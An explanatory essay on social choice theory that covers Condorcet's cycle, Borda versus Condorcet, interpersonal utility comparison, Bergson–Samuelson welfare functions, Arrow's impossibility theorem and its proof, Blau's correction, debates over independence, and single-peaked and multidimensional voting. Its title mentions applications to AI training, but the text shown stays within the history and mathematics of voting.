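# Arrow's and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems: how social choice theory answered them, and what the answers teach about AI

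## Combining rankings before 1950

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision or ranking. It covers elections, committee votes, and economic questions such as which of two tax systems leaves a society better off. Two results dominate the field. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet every condition on a short list, though each condition looks mild. Between 1973 and 1975 the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every voting rule with three or more possible winners either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Many researchers have since looked for ways around these theorems. Since about 2022, researchers have applied both the theorems and the ways around them to language models, which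 companies train on the judgments of many people.

The theory of voting is far older than Arrow. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2021) repeats a remark by the political scientist Iain McLean that scholars discovered it four times and lost it three times. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa worked on it in the Middle Ages, with church elections in mind. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, both members of the French Academy of Sciences, started again in the 1780s. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, took it up in the nineteenth century because of decisions at his Oxford college, and Arrow made the fourth discovery.

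### Profiles, rules and Condorcet's cycle

An *option* is anything people might rank or choose: a candidate, a policy, a distribution of income. Each person ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Her ranking is complete if it covers every pair of options, and transitive if, whenever she puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also puts x at least as high as z. A *profile* is the list of everyone's rankings of the same options. A *social ordering* is a complete and transitive ranking for the group, with ties allowed. An *aggregation rule* is a function from profiles to a result, which may be a social ordering, a winner or a lottery over options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, in Arrow's framing, people look for a rule before they know anyone's preferences, so the rule has to work for many profiles that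 will never occur.

With two options, a majority vote does the job. With three it can break down. Suppose that three voters rank A, B and C as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. If the group's preference were transitive, A would have to beat C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Pairwise majority voting has produced a cycle instead of an ordering, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer the same other option.

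Condorcet published a larger case in his *Essai* of 1785, parts of which Barnett translates. Of 60 voters, 33 prefer A to B, 42 prefer B to C and 35 prefer C to A. Condorcet did not think this cycle made majority voting unworkable. Barnett explains that he regarded an election much like a jury trial, with a correct answer that each voter has some chance of seeing, and treated the votes as evidence. A cycle then means that the evidence conflicts, and Condorcet's remedy was to drop the proposition with the weakest support, which here is "A is better than B", with 33 votes. The two remaining propositions put B above C and C above A, so B wins. His instructions for elections with more candidates are vague, and later scholars have had to reconstruct what he meant. The remedy also doesn't resolve the three-voter cycle above, because all its majorities are the same size.

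### Borda against Condorcet

Borda and Condorcet had the same complaint about plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In *On elections by ballot*, a memoir printed in 1784, Borda imagined 21 voters. Eight put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins. But the 13 voters who did not name A all put A last, so A would lose to either B or C by 13 to 8 in a two-way vote. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third, weaker than either. He thought the fault was that the ballot collects too little information, since a voter who names B cannot report what she thinks of C.

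Both men therefore wanted voters to submit whole rankings. They disagreed about what to do with them.

*Borda's rule* gives points by position. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. An option's total is its Borda score, and the highest score wins. (Borda used 3, 2 and 1, which adds the same amount to every total.) He gave two reasons for the equal steps. If a voter ranks A, B, C, there is no reason to think she rates B closer to A than to C, or the reverse, so the two gaps should count the same. And since the voters are equals, a given position should be worth the same on every ballot.

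Borda also noticed that an option's score equals the total number of votes it would get if the group held a separate vote on every pair of options. A voter who ranks an option above two others gives it 2 points, and she would also vote for it against each of those two.

Condorcet's method starts from the same pairwise contests but keeps only the winner of each, and uses the number of votes only to break cycles. An option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes is now called a *Condorcet winner*. Condorcet's principle is that such an option should win the election if one exists.

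In Borda's 21-voter case the two methods agree on C. A profile of only five voters is enough to separate them:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. (The *majority margin* of A over B is the number of people who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A, which here is 1.) But B wins the Borda count with 7 points, from two first places and three second places. A gets 6 points from three first places, and C gets 2 from two second places.

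A supporter of Condorcet would object that most of these voters prefer A to B, and that most even rank A first. B leads only because of C, which all five voters rank below B. Without C on the ballot, A leads B by 3 points to 2. It seems odd that an option with no chance of winning should decide between the other two.

A defender of Borda would point out that if B wins, A's three supporters still get their second choice, whereas if A wins, B's two supporters get their last. Borda's points reflect this difference, which a count of majorities leaves out. But the argument relies on equal steps between ranks, which Borda justified on the grounds that he had no reason to assume anything else. If A's three supporters find B almost as bad as C, the points overstate how content they would be with B.

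Borda had worked out how large a plurality must be to rule out this kind of reversal. In the worst case for A, y of the E voters put A first and B second, and the rest put B first and A last. A then scores 2y and B scores 2(E − y) + y = 2E − y. A beats B only if 3y > 2E, that is, if more than two thirds of the voters put A first. In the five-voter profile, A has only three fifths. With m options the threshold rises to (m − 1)/m, and Borda remarked that once there are as many candidates as voters, only a unanimous first choice is sure to win.

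Condorcet attributed the points system to an unnamed "celebrated Geometer" and answered it with an example of 81 voters, which Barnett reports. A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first and 31 second, and each has 11 third places. B therefore leads A by eight times the difference in value between a first and a second place, and wins under any points that value a first place more highly. This is a stronger case than the five-voter profile, where the result depends on the choice of points. If a first place there is worth 1, a second place s and a third place 0, then A has 3 points and B has 2 + 3s, so B wins only if s is above one third. Barnett knows of no recorded reply from Borda. From 1952, theorists tried to settle the matter by finding axioms that favour one rule or the other.

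### What a ranking leaves out

Part of the quarrel is about information that neither man had. A ranking is *ordinal* information, which gives only the order of the options. *Cardinal* information also gives the relative size of the differences between them. Suppose that each of the three A supporters rates A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the other two rate B at 10, C at 1 and A at 0. The ratings add up to 30 for A and 47 for B. If the three rate B at 1 instead of 9, nobody's ranking changes, but B's total drops to 23, below A's 30.

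Adding ratings also requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person's 10 stands for as much as another's. If the two B supporters in the last set of ratings feel everything twice as strongly as the rest, their numbers should double, giving B 43 against A's 30. Doubling changes neither the two voters' rankings nor the relative sizes of the differences between each voter's own ratings.

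The English economist William Stanley Jevons had seen this difficulty in the nineteenth century. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens with a passage in which he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could ever detect the difference if it ran equally in all directions. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism judges policies by the total happiness they produce, so its followers needed the comparison that Jevons thought unavailable.

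In the 1930s the objection became the majority view among economists, and the British economist Lionel Robbins did the most to bring this about. Robbins (1932) held that economic analysis takes each person's scale of valuation as given and works out what follows; as economists, he wrote, "we cannot go behind changes in individual valuations". He was criticizing a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound brings a person less utility the richer she already is, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total utility. But the premise only compares one person's utility at different levels of income, and no observation of what two people buy or choose can show that the poor person gains more than the rich one loses.

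Meanwhile, economists were finding that they did not need utility amounts for other purposes. Indifference curves, which join combinations of goods a consumer likes equally well, let them derive her demand from her ranking alone. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* connects this "ordinalist revolution" with the general acceptance of Robbins's position that minds are closed to one another.

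The argument works against anyone who presents a sum of utilities as a measured fact, but it does not prove that comparisons between people are meaningless. According to an article on Mises Wire, Robbins did not claim that they were when he returned to the subject in 1938. He considered them value judgments, which economists could make only by stepping outside their science.

### Bergson and Samuelson

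Without comparisons, economists could still call a change an improvement if somebody gained and nobody lost. Few policies pass that test. Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 proposed a way to go further: state the necessary value judgments openly, as a mathematical function. In its individualistic form a Bergson–Samuelson welfare function is

$$W = F(U_1, U_2, \ldots, U_n),$$

where $U_i$ is a number that represents person i's ranking of the possible states of society, and F rises whenever any one of these numbers rises while the rest stay fixed. If everyone prefers x to y, then W is higher at x, which is the requirement known as the Pareto condition. Bentham's sum is one possible F. Another might give most weight to whoever is worst off.

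The numbers $U_i$ need only be ordinal. If we cube all of person 1's numbers, her ranking stays the same, and we can rewrite F so that W ranks the states of society as before. F adds a judgment about when one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Robbins had denied that science could supply such a judgment, and Bergson and Samuelson agreed, treating it as an ethical premise that must come from whoever proposes F. Economists could then separate the conclusions that hold for every F of this form, mainly conditions for efficient production and exchange, from those that depend on a particular opinion about distribution.

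However, a function F applies only to one profile, the preferences people actually have. If their tastes change, the economist may write down an unrelated F. The economist Ian Little defended this freedom in 1952. He wrote that changed tastes bring "a new world and a new order", and he saw no reason why the new order should correspond to the old one. This is coherent when a single observer does the ranking, but it doesn't help a group whose members each favour a different F and need a procedure for reaching one result.

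### Arrow's change of question

Arrow wanted such a procedure. He borrowed the name "social welfare function" but used it to mean an aggregation rule that assigns a social ordering to every possible profile. He kept the ordinalism of the 1930s. He wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, so his rules take only rankings as input.

Arrow's larger departure from earlier work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was his method. Borda, Condorcet, Dodgson and, in 1948, the Scottish economist Duncan Black had each studied how particular rules behave. Arrow started with properties that a rule ought to have, such as respect for unanimous preferences and the absence of a dictator, and asked which rules have them all.

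This let him deal with rules that nobody had yet invented. Three voters who rank three options without ties can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Even without ties in the social ordering, a rule can assign any of six orderings to each profile, so there are 6 to the power of 216 possible rules, a 169-digit number. Finding one fault in the Borda count and another in Condorcet's method rules out only two of them.

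## Arrow's theorem, 1950 to 1963

Arrow first published his theorem in 1950, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. He expanded the paper into a book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, the following year. Julian Blau found a mistake in the theorem in 1957. Arrow corrected it in the book's second edition in 1963, and textbooks still state the theorem's conditions in much the same form.

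### The five conditions

Let X be the set of options, and number the people from 1 to n. The expression $x \succsim_i y$ means that person i ranks x at least as high as y, and $x \succ_i y$ means that she strictly prefers x to y. The same symbols without a subscript describe the group's ranking. An aggregation rule f turns each profile $(\succsim_1, \ldots, \succsim_n)$ into a group ranking $\succsim$. Arrow's conditions on f are these:

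- *Unrestricted domain*: f gives a result for every logically possible profile, that is, for every list $(\succsim_1, \ldots, \succsim_n)$ of complete and transitive rankings of X.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always complete and transitive. For all x, y and z, $x \succsim y$ or $y \succsim x$ (or both), and if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$, then $x \succsim z$.
- *Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. In symbols, if $x \succ_i y$ for every i, then $x \succ y$.
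- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or independence for short: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y. Take any two profiles and mark the second with a prime. Suppose that for every i, $x \succsim_i y$ exactly when $x \succsim'_i y$, and $y \succsim_i x$ exactly when $y \succsim'_i x$. Then $x \succsim y$ exactly when $x \succsim' y$, and $y \succsim x$ exactly when $y \succsim' x$.
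- *Non-dictatorship*: no fixed person always gets her way. There is no i such that, for every profile and every pair x and y, $x \succ_i y$ implies $x \succ y$.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and finitely many people. Sen (1999) suggests in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that these two assumptions about options and people are fairly realistic.

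Majority voting meets every condition when there are only two options. When there are three or more, a rule can meet any four of the five. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, because of Condorcet's cycles. If we allow only sets of preferences that don't produce cycles, it fails only unrestricted domain. The Borda count fails only independence. A rule that copies person 1's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. A rule that returns the same ranking whatever people want fails only Pareto. Arrow called this last one the Platonic case, after the view that the social good exists independently of anybody's desires.

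Unrestricted domain seems to be the most demanding of Arrow's conditions. There are 13 ways to rank three options, counting ties, so a rule that three people choose in advance has to handle 13³ = 2,197 combinations of rankings, or profiles. Arrow thought the usual assumptions of economists would not rule out many of them. Suppose two selfish people divide ten units of each of two goods. Person 1 can get 5 units of the first good and 1 of the second, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and person 2 gets the rest. Moving from one division to the next, each person gains a unit of one good and loses a unit of the other, so we can't tell how either of them ranks the three divisions from their selfishness alone.

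The independence condition is easy to misstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against a version that considers only whether each person ranks x at least as high as y, and not whether they rank y at least as high as x. Suppose x is a reform and y is the status quo. Everyone ranks x at least as high as y if they all prefer the reform, but also if they are all indifferent. Under the misstated condition, a group that adopts the reform in the first case could not keep the status quo in the second. Arrow's condition allows the group to choose differently, because people's preferences between x and y differ in the two cases.

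### The proof

In his 1950 paper, Arrow uses the case of two people to show why a rule cannot declare a tie whenever they disagree about a pair of options. Suppose it did, and let person 1 rank the options x, y, z and person 2 rank them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the group must put x above y. They disagree about y and z, so those two tie. Transitivity then puts x above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so those two should tie, which is a contradiction. For at least one pair, then, the rule must sometimes side with one person against the other. The rest of the argument shows that a rule that does this once must side with that person on every pair.

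The general proof uses decisive groups. A group of people is *decisive* for x over y if the rule puts x above y whenever all the members strictly prefer x to y, no matter what anyone else prefers. It is *almost decisive* for x over y if the rule puts x above y whenever all the members prefer x and everybody else prefers y. The textbook chapter *Arrow’s impossibility result* gives a version of the proof close to Arrow's of 1963 and Sen's of 1970.

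*Step one: a group that is almost decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair.* Suppose that group G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third option. Consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | x, then y, then z |
| Everyone else | y above both x and z, with x and z in any order |

Unrestricted domain ensures that the rule gives a social ordering here. The ordering puts x above y because G is almost decisive for that pair. It puts y above z by the Pareto condition, since everyone prefers y to z. Because the ordering is transitive, it also puts x above z.

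Independence requires the rule's ranking of x and z to depend only on how people rank x and z. Everyone in G prefers x to z, and we left everyone else's preferences between x and z open. So the rule must put x above z whenever everyone in G prefers x to z, which means G is decisive for x over z.

A second profile lets us replace the other option in the pair. Let the members of G rank z, then x, then y, and let everyone else put z and y, in any order, above x. Pareto puts z above x, G's power puts x above y, and transitivity puts z above y. By independence, G is decisive for z over y.

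We can get from any pair to any other by repeating these two replacements. From x over y we reach x over z, then y over z, then y over x, then z over x. One more replacement, from x over z, brings us back to x over y, for which G is now fully decisive. The same method covers further options. The textbook chapter calls this a contagion property.

If G has only one member, she is a dictator. This completes Arrow's two-person case, since a rule for two people must follow one person's preference over the other's on some pair, and by step one it then follows hers on every pair.

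*Step two: a decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.* The group of all n people is decisive, by Pareto. Take any decisive group G with at least two members and split it into two parts, each with at least one member. Unrestricted domain lets us consider the following profile, which is Condorcet's cycle with groups in the place of the three voters:

| People | First | Second | Third |
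|---|---|---|---|
| First part of G | x | y | z |
| Second part of G | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

Everyone in G prefers y to z, so the rule ranks y above z. Because a social ordering must be complete, the rule must also rank x against z, which gives two cases.

If the rule ranks x above z, it does so even though only the first part of G prefers x to z and everyone else prefers z to x. By independence, it must then rank x above z in every profile with these same preferences between x and z. The first part is therefore almost decisive for x over z, and by step one it is decisive for every pair.

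If the rule ranks z at least as high as x, then y is above x by transitivity, because y is above z. Only the second part of G prefers y to x, so by independence that part is almost decisive for y over x, and by step one it is decisive for every pair.

Either way, one part of G is decisive. If that part has more than one member, we split it again. Since the number of people is finite, we eventually reach a decisive group with one member. She is decisive for every pair, so she is a dictator, which violates non-dictatorship and proves the theorem. The theorem assumes a finite population because with infinitely many people the splitting might go on forever.

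Majority voting with three voters shows what the proof rules out. Any two voters are decisive for every pair of alternatives. If we split two such voters and use the profile in step two, the majorities rank y above z, z above x and x above y. To avoid this cycle, the rule would have to reverse at least one of these rankings or turn it into a tie. Step two shows that even with a tie, the rule still ranks some pair of alternatives as one voter does, against the other two.

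### Blau's correction

Arrow's 1950 paper uses two conditions instead of a Pareto condition. The first, *positive association*, requires that if x moves up in some people's rankings and nothing else changes, x stays above every option it was already above in the social ranking. The second requires that the rule not be *imposed*. A rule is imposed if, for some pair of options x and y, it ranks x at least as high as y no matter what people prefer.

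Pareto follows from these two requirements and independence. Since the rule is not imposed, it puts x above y in some profile. If x moves to the top of everybody's ranking in that profile, x stays above y by positive association. Everybody now prefers x to y, so by independence the rule puts x above y in every profile where everybody has that preference.

Arrow's domain condition was also weaker in 1950. He required only that people be free to rank some set of three options in any way. Blau objected in 1957 that with this condition the theorem is "in fact false in general". Eichinger (2009) describes his counterexample in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*. There are four options, a, b, c and d, and at least three people, one of them named Glutton. People may rank a, b and c however they like, but each must put d first or last, and everyone else must put it at the opposite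 end from Glutton. The rule copies Glutton's ranking of a, b and c, then puts d where the others put it.

This rule always returns an ordering, and it satisfies independence, positive association and non-imposition. Glutton is not a dictator, since he always loses on d, and neither is anyone else, since he overrules them on a, b and c. The proof breaks down in step one. To extend Glutton's power from a over b to a over d, we would need a profile in which he ranks a, b, d while the others put b above both a and d. Everyone would then rank d last, which the domain excludes.

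Blau restored the theorem by letting people rank all the options in any way, which is the modern condition of unrestricted domain. Eichinger points out that Arrow was vague about which profiles are admissible, so it is hard to say exactly how Arrow's condition compares with the one Blau refuted.

### How the Borda count breaks independence

Return to the five-voter profile, with three voters for A, B, C and two for B, C, A, where B beats A in the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Now let two of the three A-voters move B to last place:

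| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A still has 6 points, from three first places. B has 5, from two first places and one second place, and C has 4, from four second places. The group's order of A and B has flipped, even though the same three voters prefer A to B as before and only the voters' opinions about C have changed.

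A defender of Borda can reply that these opinions are informative, since a voter who puts C between A and B may see a larger gap between A and B. Arrow recognised that independence excludes this inference. In his account, the conditions prevent a rule from comparing people's utilities, whether by measuring them directly or by using people's attitudes to other options. Someone who accepts Robbins's doubts about such comparisons may welcome the restriction, but if rankings carry rough evidence about strength of preference, independence prevents a rule from using it.

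### Arguments over independence

In his first argument, Arrow imagined an election in which a candidate dies after voters have ranked all the candidates. Surely, he wrote, officials should strike the dead candidate's name from every ballot and find the winner from what remains. Otherwise the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He added an example in which the Borda count fails this test. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four positions, x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If officials strike out y and count again with three candidates, x and z tie, even though every voter ranks y below x.

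Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that Arrow had confused independence with a different condition. In the story, the list of available candidates changes but nobody's preferences do, whereas independence concerns what happens when preferences change and the options stay the same. A committee could compute the Borda ranking once from the full ballots and, if a candidate died, strike that name from the result. In the original five-voter profile the ranking is B, A, C. If C dies, B still ranks above A, but the committee's rule violates independence.

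Arrow can be defended, and Bordes and Tideman took his side against Hansson in 1991. Arrow wanted officials to find the winner from the shortened ballots alone. If they do, any two profiles that agree about the surviving candidates must produce the same winner, which is what independence requires. But this argument needs a procedure that officials can run again on a shorter list of candidates. Arrow's f takes rankings of one fixed set of options, and none of the other conditions requires anyone to run it again when an option disappears.

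In 1963 Arrow added a second argument for independence. He argued that welfare judgments should rest on observable behaviour, and that we could at best observe people's preferences among options available to society, never among unavailable ones. The economist Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls independence an "unfortunate idea" and blames it on this way of thinking. He traces that thinking to logical positivism, the philosophical movement that tied a claim's meaning to its verification.

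Hansson had a narrower reply, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The observability argument concerns the set of available options, but independence applies to every pair of options. If A, B and C are all available, we can observe what people think of C, yet independence prevents us from using that information to rank A and B.

Arrow could answer that one social ordering has to serve on every occasion, including those when only A and B are available. If nobody can find out on those occasions what people think of C, the ranking of A and B should not depend on those opinions. This position is consistent, but it assumes that preferences about unavailable options are hidden. That may be roughly true when we infer preferences from market purchases, but it is false in an election, because a voter can rank an unavailable option on her ballot as easily as any other.

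The political scientist Gerry Mackie (2003) thought that the word "irrelevant" had misled people. In the American presidential election of 2000, whether voters collectively preferred Gore to Bush should not depend on their opinions of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Nader was a relevant alternative in the ordinary sense, and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of Gore and Bush.

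An example about bread and wine makes a better case for Arrow, because it relies on fairness and not on what we can observe. Everyone agrees to give wine-lovers more wine and less bread than abstainers, but then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers' past taste for wine did not entitle them to more than an equal share of the bread, since tastes for unattainable things should have no bearing on a choice among attainable ones. He acknowledged that this was a value judgment, valid "to me at least". The example also supports only part of the condition. Even when the wine still exists, independence stops a rule from using people's taste for wine to rank two divisions of the bread, and the example gives no reason for that. Iain McLean has defended independence on the different ground that rules which violate it invite strategic voting.

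### What else a rule may consider

Independence limits which preferences count, but it does not exclude everything other than preferences, as some descriptions suggest. A rule that satisfies it may still treat different pairs of options differently because of facts about the options themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Peter and Paul. In state S, Peter is rich and Paul is very poor, and moving a little of Peter's wealth to Paul produces state T. In state S\*, Paul is rich and Peter is poor, and moving some of Peter's wealth to Paul produces T\*. Each man wants more for himself, so Paul prefers T to S and T\* to S\*, and Peter prefers the reverse. The pattern of preferences is the same in both cases, but an egalitarian would want to rank T above S and S\* above T\*. Independence permits this because it only constrains how the rule treats the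 same pair of states in different profiles.

The condition of *strong neutrality* forbids it. If people's preferences between x and y match their preferences between z and w, the group must rank the two pairs alike, so only preferences matter. This is an ordinal version of what Sen calls *welfarism*. Paul Samuelson wrote of a similar case that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

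However, the egalitarian loses this freedom if she also accepts the rest of Arrow's conditions. Suppose her rule puts T above S when Paul wants the transfer and Peter does not. By independence, Paul is then almost decisive for T over S. By step one of the proof, he is decisive for every pair, so the rule must also put T\* above S\*, taking from the poor man to give to the rich one. Independence alone does not exclude facts about wealth, but if the rule also satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering and Pareto, those facts can affect the ranking only when the dictator is indifferent.

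### One profile or many

Arrow believed his theorem also applied to Bergson's welfare function. He argued that if tastes can vary widely, no such function can meet his conditions and always produce an ordering. Bergson and Samuelson's supporters answered with Little's objection that when tastes change, the new social ranking need not resemble the old one.

Samuelson wrote in 1967 that his approach needs only one profile, but he added that "it could be any one". Sen inferred in 1977 that a Bergson–Samuelson function does cover every profile. In his view, Samuelson rejected any condition that links the results at different profiles, including independence. Fleurbaey and Mongin made the same point in 2005. On this reading, the dispute is over independence rather than how many profiles a rule should handle. Little's objection then fits easily into Arrow's framework as a case for keeping unrestricted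 domain and dropping independence. Without independence, though, a change in tastes that has nothing to do with x and y may reverse the group's ranking of them.

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, tried to rule out this way of avoiding Arrow's theorem by proving impossibility theorems about a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality within the profile, which requires that if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the group must too. Neutrality lets the proof carry a conclusion from one pair of options to another, where Arrow's proof uses independence to carry it from one profile to another. If there are enough options and people rank them in sufficiently varied orders, a version of Arrow's proof works within the single profile.

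Samuelson was not persuaded. In 1977 he ridiculed the neutrality condition with a story about redistributing chocolate, which has the same structure as the case of Peter and Paul. Someone who cares about who is rich and who is poor has no reason to accept neutrality, whether in one profile or in many. Aanund Hylland (1986) also questioned what "dictator" means when there is only one profile. In that case, a dictator is simply someone whose preferences agree with the group's on every pair. She may have no special power and happen to be on the winning side each time. In Arrow's theorem, the dictator gets her way in every possible profile, including those where everyone else disagrees with her.

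### Arrow's view of his conditions

Many readers drew broad conclusions from the theorem. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that it makes the idea of democracy as government by the will of the people meaningless. Economists grew gloomy about their field. Sen recalls William Baumol's remark in 1965 that statements about the significance of welfare economics had come to resemble obituary notices. Pearce thinks the profession misread the theorem as a disturbing paradox and so gave up on useful work.

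Arrow wrote in 1950 that his conditions "are of course value judgments" and that people could question them. On that view, the theorem shows that the conditions cannot all be met but leaves open which to give up. At the time, Arrow chose to keep independence and the ban on comparing utilities. He admitted that one could dispute whether a group must have a consistent ordering, but he thought dropping that requirement would have such radical consequences that it was worth seeing what followed from keeping it. That left unrestricted domain as the condition to relax, and he concluded that a satisfactory rule was possible only if we could know in advance that people's preferences were similar enough in some respect.

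## Limiting which preferences can occur, from 1948

Duncan Black had already described one such similarity in 1948. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high or candidates from left to right. A person's preferences are *single-peaked* on that line if she has one favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. Black's condition is that everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. People may still have favourites at opposite ends, and each may prefer either of two options that lie on different sides of her favourite.

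Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, pairwise majority voting always produces an ordering. The top option is the favourite of the *median voter*, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line.

### Why the median wins

Let m be the median voter's favourite and y any option to its right. Every voter whose favourite is m or lies to the left of m prefers m to y, because y is further from her favourite in the same direction. These voters include the median voter and everyone on her left, so they are more than half of the electorate. The same argument with left and right swapped covers options to the left of m, so m beats every other option.

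The five-voter profile, with three voters for A, B, C and two for B, C, A, is single-peaked on the line A–B–C. In order along the line, the voters' favourites are A, A, A, B, B, and the median, A, is the Condorcet winner. All five voters prefer B to C, so the majority ordering is A, B, C. The Borda count still elects B. Single-peakedness prevents majority cycles, but it does not guarantee that the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner.

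In 1966 Amartya Sen gave a wider condition, *value restriction*. It requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks best of the three, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it, since the option that lies between the other two on the line is never ranked worst. So do preferences over any three candidates when one is so polarising that everyone ranks that candidate either first or last.

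The proof is short if nobody's ranking has ties and the number of voters is odd. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so one voter ranks the options x > y > z, another y > z > x, and a third z > x > y. Among these three, each option is best once, middle once and worst once, which value restriction forbids. If no three options form a cycle, the majority ranking is an ordering, so this also proves the rest of Black's theorem.

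### Even numbers and phantom ballots

With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two voters and three options. One voter ranks the options C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, so both rankings are single-peaked on the line B–C–A. A ties with B and B ties with C, so transitivity requires A to tie with C, but both voters prefer C to A.

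One repair is to add a "phantom" voter whose ballot is fixed and must also be single-peaked on the line. If the phantom ranks the options C, B, A, the majority ordering is C, B, A. Independence still holds because the phantom's ballot never changes, and Pareto holds because the real voters outnumber the phantom. But whoever writes the phantom's ballot decides which options win ties. Hervé Moulin introduced phantom voters in 1980 to describe rules under which nobody gains by misreporting her preferences.

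With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, as long as nobody is the median voter in every profile. But the restriction excludes many rankings. For k options on a line, only $2^{k-1}$ of the $k!$ possible rankings without ties are single-peaked. That is 4 of 6 with three options, 16 of 120 with five, and 512 of 3,628,800 (about one in 7,000) with ten.

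### Two or more dimensions

Many decisions involve more than one dimension. Suppose three councillors are choosing changes to the budgets for roads and schools, in millions. Ann wants no change, (0, 0). Bob wants 40 more for roads, (40, 0), and Carol wants 40 more for schools, (0, 40). Of any two proposals, each councillor prefers the one closer to their favourite in straight-line distance.

No proposal can beat all the others. If a proposal is off the straight line through Ann's and Bob's favourites, moving it directly towards that line brings it closer to both of them, so they would vote for the move. The same is true of the other two pairs. No point lies on all three lines, so two of the councillors can always agree on a change.

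Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters, a policy can typically survive every majority challenge only if it is one voter's favourite and the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. A small change in one voter's favourite can destroy this balance. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, call such symmetry highly unlikely in large national elections.

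Richard McKelvey proved a more striking result in 1976. If voters judge policies by distance, as the councillors do, and no policy survives every challenge, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. In the following chain, each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one:

| Proposal (roads, schools) | Distance from Ann's favourite | Bob's | Carol's | Votes for the change |
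|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| (29, 29) | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Bob, Carol |
| (29, −28) | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ann, Bob |
| (−28, −28) | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | Ann, Carol |
| (67, 67) | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | Bob, Carol |

After four votes, the council has a budget that all three members like much less than the one they started with. Whoever chose the order of proposals could have led the council to almost any budget.

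McKelvey's theorem establishes only that such a chain exists, though it is sometimes taken as a prediction that majority rule produces chaos. To use the chain, an agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences, be free to propose anything and be able to stop the voting at will. Voters must also back whichever of the two proposals they prefer at each vote, without looking ahead. If Bob and Carol had foreseen (67, 67), they would have rejected (29, 29) at the first vote. If anyone could propose (10, 10) again at the end, it would win unanimously. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued in 1981 that the procedures of real legislatures keep decisions stable even when majorities cycle.

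### Riker, Mackie and Ingham

Riker used results like these to argue against the idea of a popular will. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and when majorities cycle, the outcome may depend on who controls the agenda. Someone who sees only the outcome can't tell which of these happened. Riker concluded that election outcomes are meaningless as statements of what the people want, though elections remain useful for removing bad officials. He supported this with historical cases in which he believed majorities had cycled.

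Mackie answered that cycles are rare in practice, and he disputed Riker's historical cases. If he is right, most elections have an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, and Arrow's unrestricted domain includes many profiles that rarely occur.

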